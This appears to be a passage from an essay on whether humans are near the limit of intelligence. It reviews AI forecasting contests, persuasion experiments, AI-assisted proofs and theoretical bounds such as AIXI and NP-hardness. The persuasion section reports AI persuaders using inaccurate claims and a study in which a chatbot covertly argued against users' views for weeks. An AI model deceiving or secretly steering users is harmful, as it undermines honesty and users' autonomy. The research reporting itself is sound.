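Harmful mutations could explain why people vary in ability even without any of these trade-offs. Each generation adds new mutations, some of which make brains work slightly worse, and natural selection removes them only gradually. The number of harmful mutations in the population settles where selection removes them as fast as they arise. People still carry different numbers of them, and so differ in ability.

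AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* concludes that variation in human intelligence is very little evidence of how hard it is to build a better mind. The variation depends on how often mutations occur, how much harm each one does and how strong selection is, and it would exist whether better designs were easy to find or impossible. Breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, but this doesn't mean adding a random part would improve it.

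The cleverest people may have the same design as everyone else, with fewer faults. Katja Grace gives the example of a yard full of rocket cars that look nearly identical, though some go at hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. The slow cars already contain nearly all the work of designing a fast car, and are slow because of faults such as a broken fuel tank (Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*). An amateur whose home-made car is almost as fast as the slowest of them would therefore be wrong to think that a few small changes will soon make it fast too.

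This is a strong objection to inferring from Einstein that engineers could easily go beyond him. It is a weaker objection to Hsu, because the mutation theory predicts the rare, mostly harmful variants he describes. In his example, someone six standard deviations above average would still carry about 820 harmful variants, compared with the usual 1,000. If mutations explain most of the variation, even von Neumann carried most of the usual harmful variants, and a person with none could be considerably abler than anyone in history.

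How much abler a person without harmful mutations would be depends on whether the mutations' effects add up. Removing the last few might raise ability a great deal or hardly at all. The mutation theory gives some reason to expect room for improvement within the human design, but it leaves open how much better other designs could be.

### How wide the human range is

In chess and Go, machines took decades to get from beginner to champion, which is slower than an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky implies. He has argued that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is tiny compared with the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee, because human brains are so alike. If so, a machine that reached the bottom of the human range should pass the top almost immediately.

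In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), Scott Alexander considers why the variation among people looks so large beside the gap between people and animals. He thinks harmful mutations explain why people vary, but not why the variation looks so large. Another possibility is that brains evolved for other purposes, so most people use their brain's computing power inefficiently when they play chess, and good players may have found a way to use more of it. Alexander doubts that this is the whole answer, because driving relies on abilities that did evolve, such as recognising objects and controlling movement, and self-driving cars also seemed stuck within the human range when he wrote.

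His third idea is that a machine can be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so its overall result falls within the human range. That happens, but he finds it surprising that it should happen so often. His last idea is that humans may be so far beyond other animals that the range between a chimpanzee and Einstein is very wide. He invents a scale on which mice score 10, chimpanzees 20, the average person 100 and Einstein 200. In support he mentions Hsu's 100 standard deviations, which he calls an IQ of "1000 or so", though it would be 1,600 if a score that high meant anything. Alexander is not very confident in any of these explanations.

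The choice of scale matters here as much as it did for chess ratings. One measure of brain size relative to body size gives 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The gap between mice and chimpanzees is larger than the gap between chimpanzees and humans as a ratio (5 against 3), but smaller by subtraction (2 against 5).

Much of the gap in skill between chess players also comes from training. A champion has spent thousands more hours on the game than a beginner. Chess results show how much people can improve with practice, but they exaggerate the differences in general ability.

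Small differences in ability can also multiply. In 1935 the psychologist David Wechsler compared human abilities that can be measured on a true scale, such as running speed. He found that the best person in a thousand was often only two or three times as good as the worst. AI Impacts cites a 1957 finding that the most productive scientists in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. Small differences in ability could produce this large difference in output if research takes several steps that all have to go well. Someone who is 60% better at each of five steps would produce about ten times as much (1.6⁵ ≈ 10.5).

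The same multiplication could continue above the human range, so a machine only moderately better than the best scientist at each step might achieve many times as much. This applies only to work where each step still has room for improvement.

If problem-solving ability had a ceiling within the human range, the best people's results should bunch together, as those of top correspondence chess players do, and extra ability should stop helping them. IQ scores can't show bunching because test makers fit them to a bell curve, but results in difficult work can. In one year of the Putnam, an American mathematics competition for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100 out of 120. Among children in the top 1% of ability, the ablest went on to achieve more than the rest. Neither result shows signs of a common limit, though both are consistent with a ceiling just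 above the best person who has ever lived.

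## Tests in forecasting, persuasion and mathematics

Narayanan and Kapoor claim that people are already close to the limit at many tasks outside games. Games, photographs and IQ scores don't test this claim, but their own examples do. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting world events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. By late 2026 researchers had held large contests in both. Mathematics is a useful comparison because a computer can check a proof, and luck plays no part in whether the proof is correct.

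### What a forecasting score can show

On the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), someone who gives an event a 70% chance scores 0.3² = 0.09 if it happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 70%, they can expect an average of

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

and nobody can expect a lower score than that. Someone who says 60% can expect 0.7 × 0.16 + 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.22. In general, if the true chance is q and the forecast is f,

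expected score = q(1 − q) + (f − q)²

The term q(1 − q) is the irreducible error, and (f − q)² is the part that a better forecaster could remove. In this example, almost all of the score is irreducible. Even someone who knows nothing and says 50% has an expected score of 0.25, only 0.04 worse than the best possible forecaster's expected score.

Luck can easily outweigh such small differences. Suppose two people each forecast 99 events that all have a true chance of 70%. One always says 70% and the other always says 60%. The one who says 60% will still get the better score in about one in seven such contests. The better forecaster's expected lead would reach twice its standard error, the usual rough test of whether a lead is real, only after about 340 events.

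The "true chance" here is the best estimate anyone could make from the available information. Nobody knows it for real events, so a contest can only show whether one forecaster has less avoidable error than another.

### AI systems against superforecasters

ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptionally good records in forecasting tournaments. The questions are about events that haven't happened yet, so nobody can look up the answers. Some are generated automatically from data such as share prices, and others come from prediction markets. Epoch AI describes the scale as running from 0% for a forecaster who is as wrong as possible to 100% for a perfect one, with 50% for an uninformed guess. Subtracting the square root of the Brier score from 1 gives all three values. By that formula, a forecaster who knew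 the true odds would score only 54% if every event had a 70% chance of happening, so the practical ceiling may be far below 100%.

The superforecasters beat every AI model in 2025, with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025). The AI company Lightning Rod reported that they were still first in early July 2026, at 69.3% on the newer scale. Later that month, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from them. For the best of these, built by Cassi AI, the p-value was 0.41. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time.

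Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions, which no AI had done before. Such questions often require judgement about one-off events, whereas the database questions favour anyone who can look up many figures quickly. Earlier in 2026, superforecasters had led the nearest AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

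Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a stake in the result, but its objections are reasonable. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts all date from 2024, when the superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts, and experiments have found that teams do better than individuals. The AI systems also answer different questions from the ones people answered, so the comparison depends on the adjustment for difficulty, which the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges becomes less reliable with time. A superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* noted that, with several systems entering every two weeks, one will eventually pass the human score by luck.

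AI systems may also be copying market prices. When researchers showed GPT-4.5 the market price for each question, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. A system that repeats the market price will be about as accurate as the people who bet, so its score won't show whether more accurate forecasts are possible.

### A live contest with hidden forecasts

Metaculus, the forecasting site, runs a tournament that avoids most of these problems. Ten professional forecasters and the bots answer the same questions at the same time, and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. Metaculus combines the ten professionals into one team and the ten best bots into another, choosing the bots by their results on other questions. A negative score means the bots did worse. On yes-or-no questions, one point is roughly a 1% difference between the probabilities the two teams gave to the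 actual outcome.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score against the professionals | Statistically clear win for the professionals |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that the professionals' lead over the bots had almost vanished by the summer, although people still had the four highest individual scores. In the spring, nine of the ten professionals had beaten every individual bot. The spring comparison used only 99 questions, and its margin of error ran from a 4.9-point lead for the professionals to a 2.4-point lead for the bots. Neither the spring nor the summer result can show which team is better.

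AI systems took first, second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants in a separate Metaculus competition that ended on 5 September 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The developer of the winning system said he had spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. This result is weaker evidence than the contest with the professionals, because the people who enter are not necessarily the best forecasters in the world.

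Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction therefore still stood in December 2026, because AI had caught up with a trained human team but had not meaningfully outperformed it. The contest tested their prediction only imperfectly. They had geopolitical events in mind, but many of the questions were about other things, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver. Human forecasters also increasingly use AI for research, so some of the human score may come from more help than the "simple automated tools" the prediction allows.

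### Whether parity is a limit

The bots went from 20 points behind the professionals to level with them in about a year. They may have reached a limit that the professionals were already at, or they may be on their way to overtaking them. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since the summer bots ran. If the gap stays near zero for later bots despite better models, a limit will look more likely.

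Most people are certainly not at the limit of forecasting ability. The Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters could tell events that would happen from events that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Superforecasters could therefore predict much of what ordinary forecasters found unpredictable.

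Sotala gives a reason to think that even the best people might have room to improve. On this account, experts learn to recognise situations through long practice, which helps only if they soon find out whether they were right. Sotala cites a 1992 review in which weather forecasters, chess masters and livestock judges perform well, while stockbrokers, parole officers and intelligence analysts perform badly. Weather forecasters repeatedly face the same kind of task and get quick feedback, whereas an intelligence analyst may wait years to learn how a crisis turned out and may never see a similar one.

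The review doesn't prove that poor feedback is the whole explanation. Share prices may be hard to predict because other traders have already acted on the available information, in which case even perfect feedback would help stockbrokers little. But an AI can practise in ways that a person can't. Its developers can give it only the news up to some past date, ask what will happen next, check its answers, erase its memory of the exercise and repeat it with different instructions. If lack of practice rather than chance limits human forecasters, this training should eventually make AI better than them.

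Forecasts of AI progress already show signs of avoidable error. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, within the year. In November, AI proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. A 5% forecast for something that happens has a Brier score of 0.95² = 0.90, close to the worst possible. One such miss could be bad luck, but Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes top forecasters underestimating AI progress every year. A better forecaster could correct errors that keep going in the same direction, unless they all come from one surprise that nobody could have foreseen.

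The same essay describes an experiment that could measure the limit, although it has a different purpose. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can save a game and replay it from the same point as often as they like. If one side wins 700 of 1,000 replays, its true chance of winning is about 70%, and the best possible expected Brier score is about 0.21. Researchers could then calculate how much of a forecaster's error is avoidable, which is impossible for real elections. However, the real world may be much less predictable than Freeciv, and AI systems have not yet been shown to forecast well on questions many years ahead.

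### Persuasion in conversation

The evidence on persuasion is less favorable to Narayanan and Kapoor. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had nearly 7,000 people hold text conversations with either an AI or a human persuader. In three of the four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked about it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something unrelated to politics.

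To give people a fair chance, the researchers ran a four-round tournament with 1,154 members of the public to find the most persuasive. They also hired 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Average change in agreement |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
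| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best members of the public from the tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI limited to human speed and length | about 10 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

No individual did better than the AI, and the most persuasive person had an estimated effect of 9.9 points. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders.

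The coaching let debaters practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They gained only about one point, which could be chance. Professional Go players improved after they began studying with programs, but they have had ten years to do so, while the debaters had eight hours of coaching. Still, the result suggests that the debaters didn't simply lack a technique they could quickly copy.

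The debaters couldn't copy the AI's speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers made the AI write about as little as a debater and wait about as long, it only tied with the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable factual claims also tended to be more persuasive. The unrestricted AI made about 37 such claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number, so false claims seem to have helped too.

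This tie fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that slowness is the main human weakness. They expected speed to matter in chess and few other tasks, and persuasion by text is one of those few. The tie doesn't show that 10 points is the most anyone could achieve in 50-word messages. The researchers had told the AI to persuade by providing information, which works best in longer messages, and a different method might work better in short ones.

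The AI models also showed no sign of having reached a common limit. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in experiments with 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, but Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. If all the models had reached a limit set by the audience's resistance, their results should have been about the same. David Rand, who worked on earlier experiments of this kind, told AFP that the "upper limit" of AI persuasion was still a question for further research (Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025)).

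### Persuading people to give money

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about actions rather than opinions. In the fourth experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence, so the AI was more than three times as effective. There is little doubt that the AI did better, but the ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

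The canvassers may be better in person than in text, and nobody has run the equivalent contest face to face. Giving away part of £1 also goes only very slightly against a person's interests. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say that no one has tested whether AI beats people at talking someone into a bad loan or a dangerous job. Such an experiment would be unethical, so this part of the prediction may stay untested for a long time.

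But they offered persuasion as an example of a task where people are already near the limit, which is wrong for text conversations. Even with preparation, practice and large prizes, the best human persuaders available were only about two-thirds as persuasive as the AI. Their prediction about forecasting still stands, but the one about persuasion survives only because of its condition about self-interest.

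### Why persuasive AI may have little influence

Most of the persuasive effect wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which narrowed the gap between them to 1.5 points. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

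Getting someone to discuss a policy with an AI may be harder than changing their mind once they do. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had the ordinary chatbot followed by a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them. The secret persuasion moved support for the policy by one percentage point, while the open conversation moved it by 21 points.

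On the finer measure, eight weeks of hints shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and one open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The gap might narrow later, because the conversation's effect would probably fade. The experiment had no human persuaders, so it can't show how much better AI is than people at persuasion. It does suggest another kind of practical ceiling, because even a more eloquent chatbot could argue only when its user raised the subject.

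Evidence from elections supports the same conclusion. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* reports that campaigns spent over $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in 2026, with no obvious effect on the results. Many of the advertisements showed scenes too absurd to believe. However, short advertisements are a poor test of conversational ability, and successful covert campaigns may have gone undetected. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, concludes more firmly that AI's success in experiments hasn't been repeated in the real world. If so, AI has a large lead in changing minds through conversation but a small one in changing national opinion, and the room for improvement depends on which of these is treated as the task.

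### Mathematics, where the answers can be checked

A system that solves an open problem in mathematics has done something no person had managed, so these problems don't cap scores at the human level. The proof can also be checked without trusting the system. In the programming language Lean, a mathematician or an AI writes out every step, and a simple program confirms that each one follows from what came before. By contrast, a forecaster who is slightly better than everyone else may need to answer hundreds of questions to show it.

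Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers in 1859, and generations of mathematicians failed to prove it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude, and written in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities (November 2026) certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for a wider family of functions. A month earlier, OpenAI had produced a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computation.

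Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way, but wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). The proof was therefore a joint result by a mathematician and an AI, and we can't tell from it exactly what either would have done alone. People may also have been closer to a proof than 167 years of failure suggests. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that a proof of the generalised hypothesis by people alone was announced on the same day. If that proof holds up, the problem was within human reach, and the AI's advantage was mainly speed.

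The proof also bears on David Deutsch's argument that people could in principle understand anything a machine could. Someone reading a line every ten seconds for eight hours a day would need 16 years to read its 17 million lines. Deutsch would expect a shorter explanation to turn up, and a version with 76,000 lines appeared within five days. It would take less than a month to read at the same pace, and Michael Rubinstein (November 2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it passed the checks too.

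FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When the tier launched in July 2025, the best AI score was about 5%. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved before. The odds of a correct answer had risen about 770-fold in some 14 months, though the revision makes this figure approximate. The 5% score in 2025 did not mean that AI was near its limit in mathematics.

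A score of 97.6% shows that one system can do what many specialists can each do in their own field. It doesn't measure how much better than the best mathematicians a system could be, because the people who wrote the problems knew the answers. Only open problems can show that it's possible to do better than the best mathematicians have.

Neither result contradicts what Narayanan and Kapoor said about forecasting, where the outcome depends partly on chance. In mathematics, all the information needed for a proof is available from the start, but people lack the time and insight to find the proof. By their classification, mathematics belongs with chess as a task limited mainly by computation. But mathematics is much harder to dismiss as a special case than chess, because physics, engineering and computer science depend on it.

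Checkable answers make AI systems' mathematical ability easier to see, and they also help the systems improve. A developer can have a system attempt millions of problems and reward it whenever the checker accepts the answer. This is the kind of quick, reliable feedback that Sotala considers necessary for expertise. Tadepalli regards it as an open question whether progress on checkable tasks will spread to vaguer ones. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks it has begun to. In 2025 he doubted that language models were suited to forecasting, partly because they seemed poor at finding new insights. He writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that their success with open mathematical problems helped to change his mind. If progress depends on feedback, AI could stay at human level on a vague task for years because nobody has found a good way to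 mark its answers, even if much better performance is possible.

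## Upper bounds from mathematics and computation

Mathematicians have proved several limits on what any problem-solver can do, but only one sets a maximum on ability as a whole. It comes from *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), which gives a formula for intelligence, informally defined as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

### A score for every possible agent

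An agent (a person or a program, for example) takes turns with an environment. On each turn it receives an observation and a reward, then chooses an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many heads two coins will show and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one head, which is correct half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice and change its guess. Almost any game, puzzle or exam fits this format.

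The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate. It has three parts:

- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. The rewards in any one environment can add up to at most 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them. The results of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list.
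- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight the environment gets. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment that takes 30 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 20.

Deep Blue scores low on this measure because it can only play chess, which takes many bits to describe and so has a small weight. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very simple program that keeps a table of its observations, actions and rewards, because that program can learn easy patterns in almost any environment.

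The weights add up to no more than 1, so no agent can score above 1. This limit means little by itself, since it follows from the cap on rewards. Hutter had already described a strategy with the highest score any agent can get, which is a more interesting result.

### The agent with the highest score

On every turn, the strategy, called AIXI, considers all the computable environments that fit what has happened so far, giving more weight to simpler ones. It then calculates the expected reward from every possible course of action and takes the best. The formula uses the same weights, so AIXI gets the highest score by definition.

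AIXI can still do worse than a much less intelligent agent in a particular environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks, "Yes or No?" Anyone who answers yes gets the note. After twelve rounds, a sensible player will have learned to say yes, but in the thirteenth the man shoots anyone who says it. A player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. AIXI has the best average performance over all environments. This is a weaker property than perfect play in chess, which guarantees a minimum result against any opponent.

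Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate K. Finding the shortest program that produces something means trying the shorter candidates, and some of those may run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify them. Suppose a program H could correctly predict whether any program would stop. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of what H predicts, running forever if H predicts that D will stop and stopping if H predicts that D will run forever. H would be wrong about D, so H can't exist. Computer scientists call a problem like this undecidable, meaning that no method gives the right answer in every case.

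Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that no future machine will get past the ceiling set by undecidability. As far as physicists know, an ordinary computer could simulate any physical process, given enough time. If so, nothing made of matter can compute what an ordinary computer can't, even with quantum effects or black holes. People are made of matter too, so undecidability doesn't prevent machines from overtaking them.

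It also rules out only a method that works for every program. For example, a programmer can write a program that tests whole numbers one by one and stops only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. Until November 2026, nobody knew whether it would stop. Levent Alpöge and Claude then found a proof that it won't, which the Lean and Mathlib communities (November 2026) certified as correct.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that ordinary programs can get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. A program could store AIXI's moves for enough early turns that the remaining rewards count for very little. But with ten possible observations per turn, a table for 100 turns would need about 10¹⁰⁰ entries, and nobody could work out what to put in them. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) acknowledges that the original measure is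 unsuitable for testing real agents directly. The highest score is therefore a theoretical ceiling that doesn't indicate where a practical ceiling might be.

### From tic-tac-toe to Go

Hutter (2012) considers what such a maximum would mean by imagining worlds that contain only one game. If that game were tic-tac-toe, a machine that thought a million times faster than a careful player would only reach the same moves sooner. Players in a chess world could keep getting closer to perfect play without reaching it.

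Hutter thinks the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player but probably not a perfect Go player. Chess has very roughly 10⁴⁵ legal positions and Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰, while the observable universe has around 10⁸⁰ atoms. Shortcuts would help, as they did with checkers, but even one that reduced the number of Go positions to its square root would leave more than 10⁸⁵ to examine. Games harder than Go are also easy to invent.

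Agents that had all reached maximum intelligence could differ only in their speed and information. If people were already near that maximum, they could follow the reasoning of a much faster machine by replaying it in slow motion. Hutter doubts that people are near it, but writes that he "cannot rule it out". Dogs are more intelligent than worms and people are more intelligent than dogs, and he sees no good argument that the series ends with us. But behaviour that once looked irrational has often turned out to make sense once someone identified the right goal, so people may be better at achieving their goals than they seem, perhaps close to the best possible.

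The formula can't settle the question, because nobody can calculate a person's score. Legg and Hutter suspected that it might not be very high, since much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from human senses. Even a high score wouldn't show that people are near the limit at the things they care about. The formula gives most weight to very simple environments, such as guessing biased coins, where people may already do almost as well as possible. A world with medicine or physics in it presumably takes many more bits to describe, so it would get little weight, and someone could score very close to the maximum while still being far from the best possible doctor or physicist.

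### The choice of reference machine

The main objection to the measure is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter define complexity relative to one general-purpose computer, the reference machine. Switching to another machine changes each length by at most a fixed number of bits, the size of a program that translates between the two. That difference hardly matters for a string a billion bits long, but the weights halve with each extra bit of length, so a 100-bit translator can change them by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

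Leike and Hutter (the inventor of AIXI) proved that the choice of reference machine can push AIXI's score close to zero. In their example, the first button an agent presses brings either the maximum reward forever or nothing forever, and the bad button is the one AIXI would press first. The reference machine is then chosen so that this environment has a program short enough to get 99.9% of the weight. AIXI now scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts with a different button scores at least 0.999.

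The choice of machine can also make AIXI itself perform badly. Leike and Hutter describe a version built on a machine that gives most weight to an environment where any departure from a fixed habit brings zero reward forever. This AIXI never tries anything else as long as the habit brings in some reward. If the habit is to predict only every third digit of a binary sequence correctly, it will do worse than random guessing. On a suitable machine, even an agent that does nothing gets almost the highest score.

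Legg and Hutter expected the choice between simple reference machines to make little difference for very intelligent agents. They may well be right, and Leike and Hutter agree that their own examples are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One attempt tried to rank machines by how easily they could imitate one another, but this problem turned out to have no solution. A bad machine also doesn't have to be very strange. Ordinary programs need only about ten extra bits to run on a machine that keeps AIXI to its habit whenever the habit's expected reward is at least a thousandth of the maximum. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) still calls the choice "highly nontrivial".

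So there is a highest score for each reference machine, but which agent gets it depends on the machine. This is a precise version of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's claim about intelligence in general, that any way of weighting the tasks is arbitrary.

Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent can match another in every computable environment and beat it in at least one. Whenever two agents behave differently, some environment rewards one and punishes the other when their actions first differ. This result depends on including environments designed to punish sensible behavior. On the much smaller set of tasks that people care about, one agent could still be better than another at everything.

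### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorem, which Chollet once used to argue that all intelligence is specialised, also depends on counting strange environments. David Wolpert and William Macready published a well-known version in 1997. The idea is easiest to see in a question from an IQ test. What comes after 2, 4, 6, 8? Nearly everyone says 10, but the formula

2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48

also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and then it gives 58. Other formulas give any next number you like. If all the continuations were equally likely, 10 would be no better a guess than 58. Wolpert and Macready proved that search methods are in the same position when every possible problem counts equally.

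If this were a cap on ability, no one could do better than guessing, and people do. As Yudkowsky replied to Chollet, the average includes worlds without any patterns, and ours isn't one of them. Patterns are rare among all the possibilities. For example, fewer than one in 1,000 strings of ones and zeros of a given length can be shortened by more than ten bits.

Legg and Hutter answered that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because it gives simple environments more weight. They acknowledged that another theorem might limit how well computable agents can score, but in 2007 they knew of none.

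### Problems that take too long

Many problems have a solution that a computer could find eventually, but not soon enough to be useful. Suppose an organiser must assign each of 100 speakers to one day of a two-day conference, subject to a long list of conditions such as "Ana speaks on Monday, or Ben speaks on Monday, or Carla speaks on Tuesday". At least one part of each condition must hold. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible timetables, or about 10³⁰. Anyone can check a timetable against the list, but finding one that works may be extremely hard.

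This problem is called 3-SAT. It belongs to NP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. "Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. The problems that a computer can also solve quickly make up the class P. 3-SAT is NP-hard, which means that a quick way to solve it would give a quick way to solve every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no quick way exists, and therefore that P differs from NP, but nobody has proved it.

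Some writers have concluded that machines can't become much more capable than people. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, a reply by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, summarizes their reasoning. They argue that most useful tasks are NP-hard or worse, so a better problem-solver will manage only slightly larger problems, gain only slightly greater rewards, and change little. The technology writer Ramez Naam gave a numerical version. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as its human designers could design a mind only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as those designers, which is about 70% of the AI's own intelligence.

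Gwern points out that Naam's AI could copy itself. He also rejects nearly every step of the general argument. NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and typical ones may be easy. An answer close to the best is often good enough. Two solvers whose running times grow at the same rate as problems get larger can still differ enormously in speed. One of them may also have far more computers, and even a slight advantage can decide a competition.

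Practical results support him on the first two points. The travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a list of cities, is NP-hard, but people have solved it exactly for 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had also found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare* quotes Ryan Williams of MIT as saying that the problem behind 3-SAT is "solved all the time in practice".

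But good approximations also leave less room for improvement. No planner, however intelligent, could shorten that world tour by more than about one part in 2,100. Like Katja Grace's fork, the tour is already so close to perfect that extra ability hardly matters. Gwern replies that a delivery company with thin profit margins would gain a lot from removing the last 1% or 2% of waste. That is true, but the potential value of a small improvement is not evidence that large ones are available.

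His point about speed depends on how fast the work grows with the size of the problem. If it grows with the square of the size, a machine a million times faster can handle problems 1,000 times as large in the same time. If the work doubles with each extra speaker at the conference, the machine can handle only about 20 more speakers, since 2²⁰ is about a million. In the second case, the critics are right that a huge advantage in computing lets a machine solve only slightly larger problems, unless someone also finds a better method.

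A complexity researcher who comments online as lazygraduatestudent accepts most of Gwern's points but objects that many problems are hard in practice as well as in theory. A commenter on the LessWrong thread *Complexity no bar to AI* calls complexity a decent guide to difficulty, especially for typical cases and approximate answers. Both objections suggest that the size of a machine's lead will depend heavily on the task, but neither shows that people are near a limit.

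### How good an approximation can be

Computer scientists can sometimes prove that even an approximate answer is hard to find. Much of this work relied on the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns a puzzle in which you colour the points of a network. Each link has a rule that pairs every colour at one end with exactly one colour at the other. If some colouring obeys all the rules, you can find it easily by trying each colour at one point and following the links from there. Khot conjectured that the puzzle becomes NP-hard if a few rules have to be broken. With enough colours, it would be NP-hard to find a colouring that obeys even 1% of the rules in a network where some colouring obeys 99%.

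OpenAI released an AI proof of the conjecture on 6 October 2026, along with a version for the proof checker Lean (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, October 2026). The proof implies that, for many problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximation is NP-hard.

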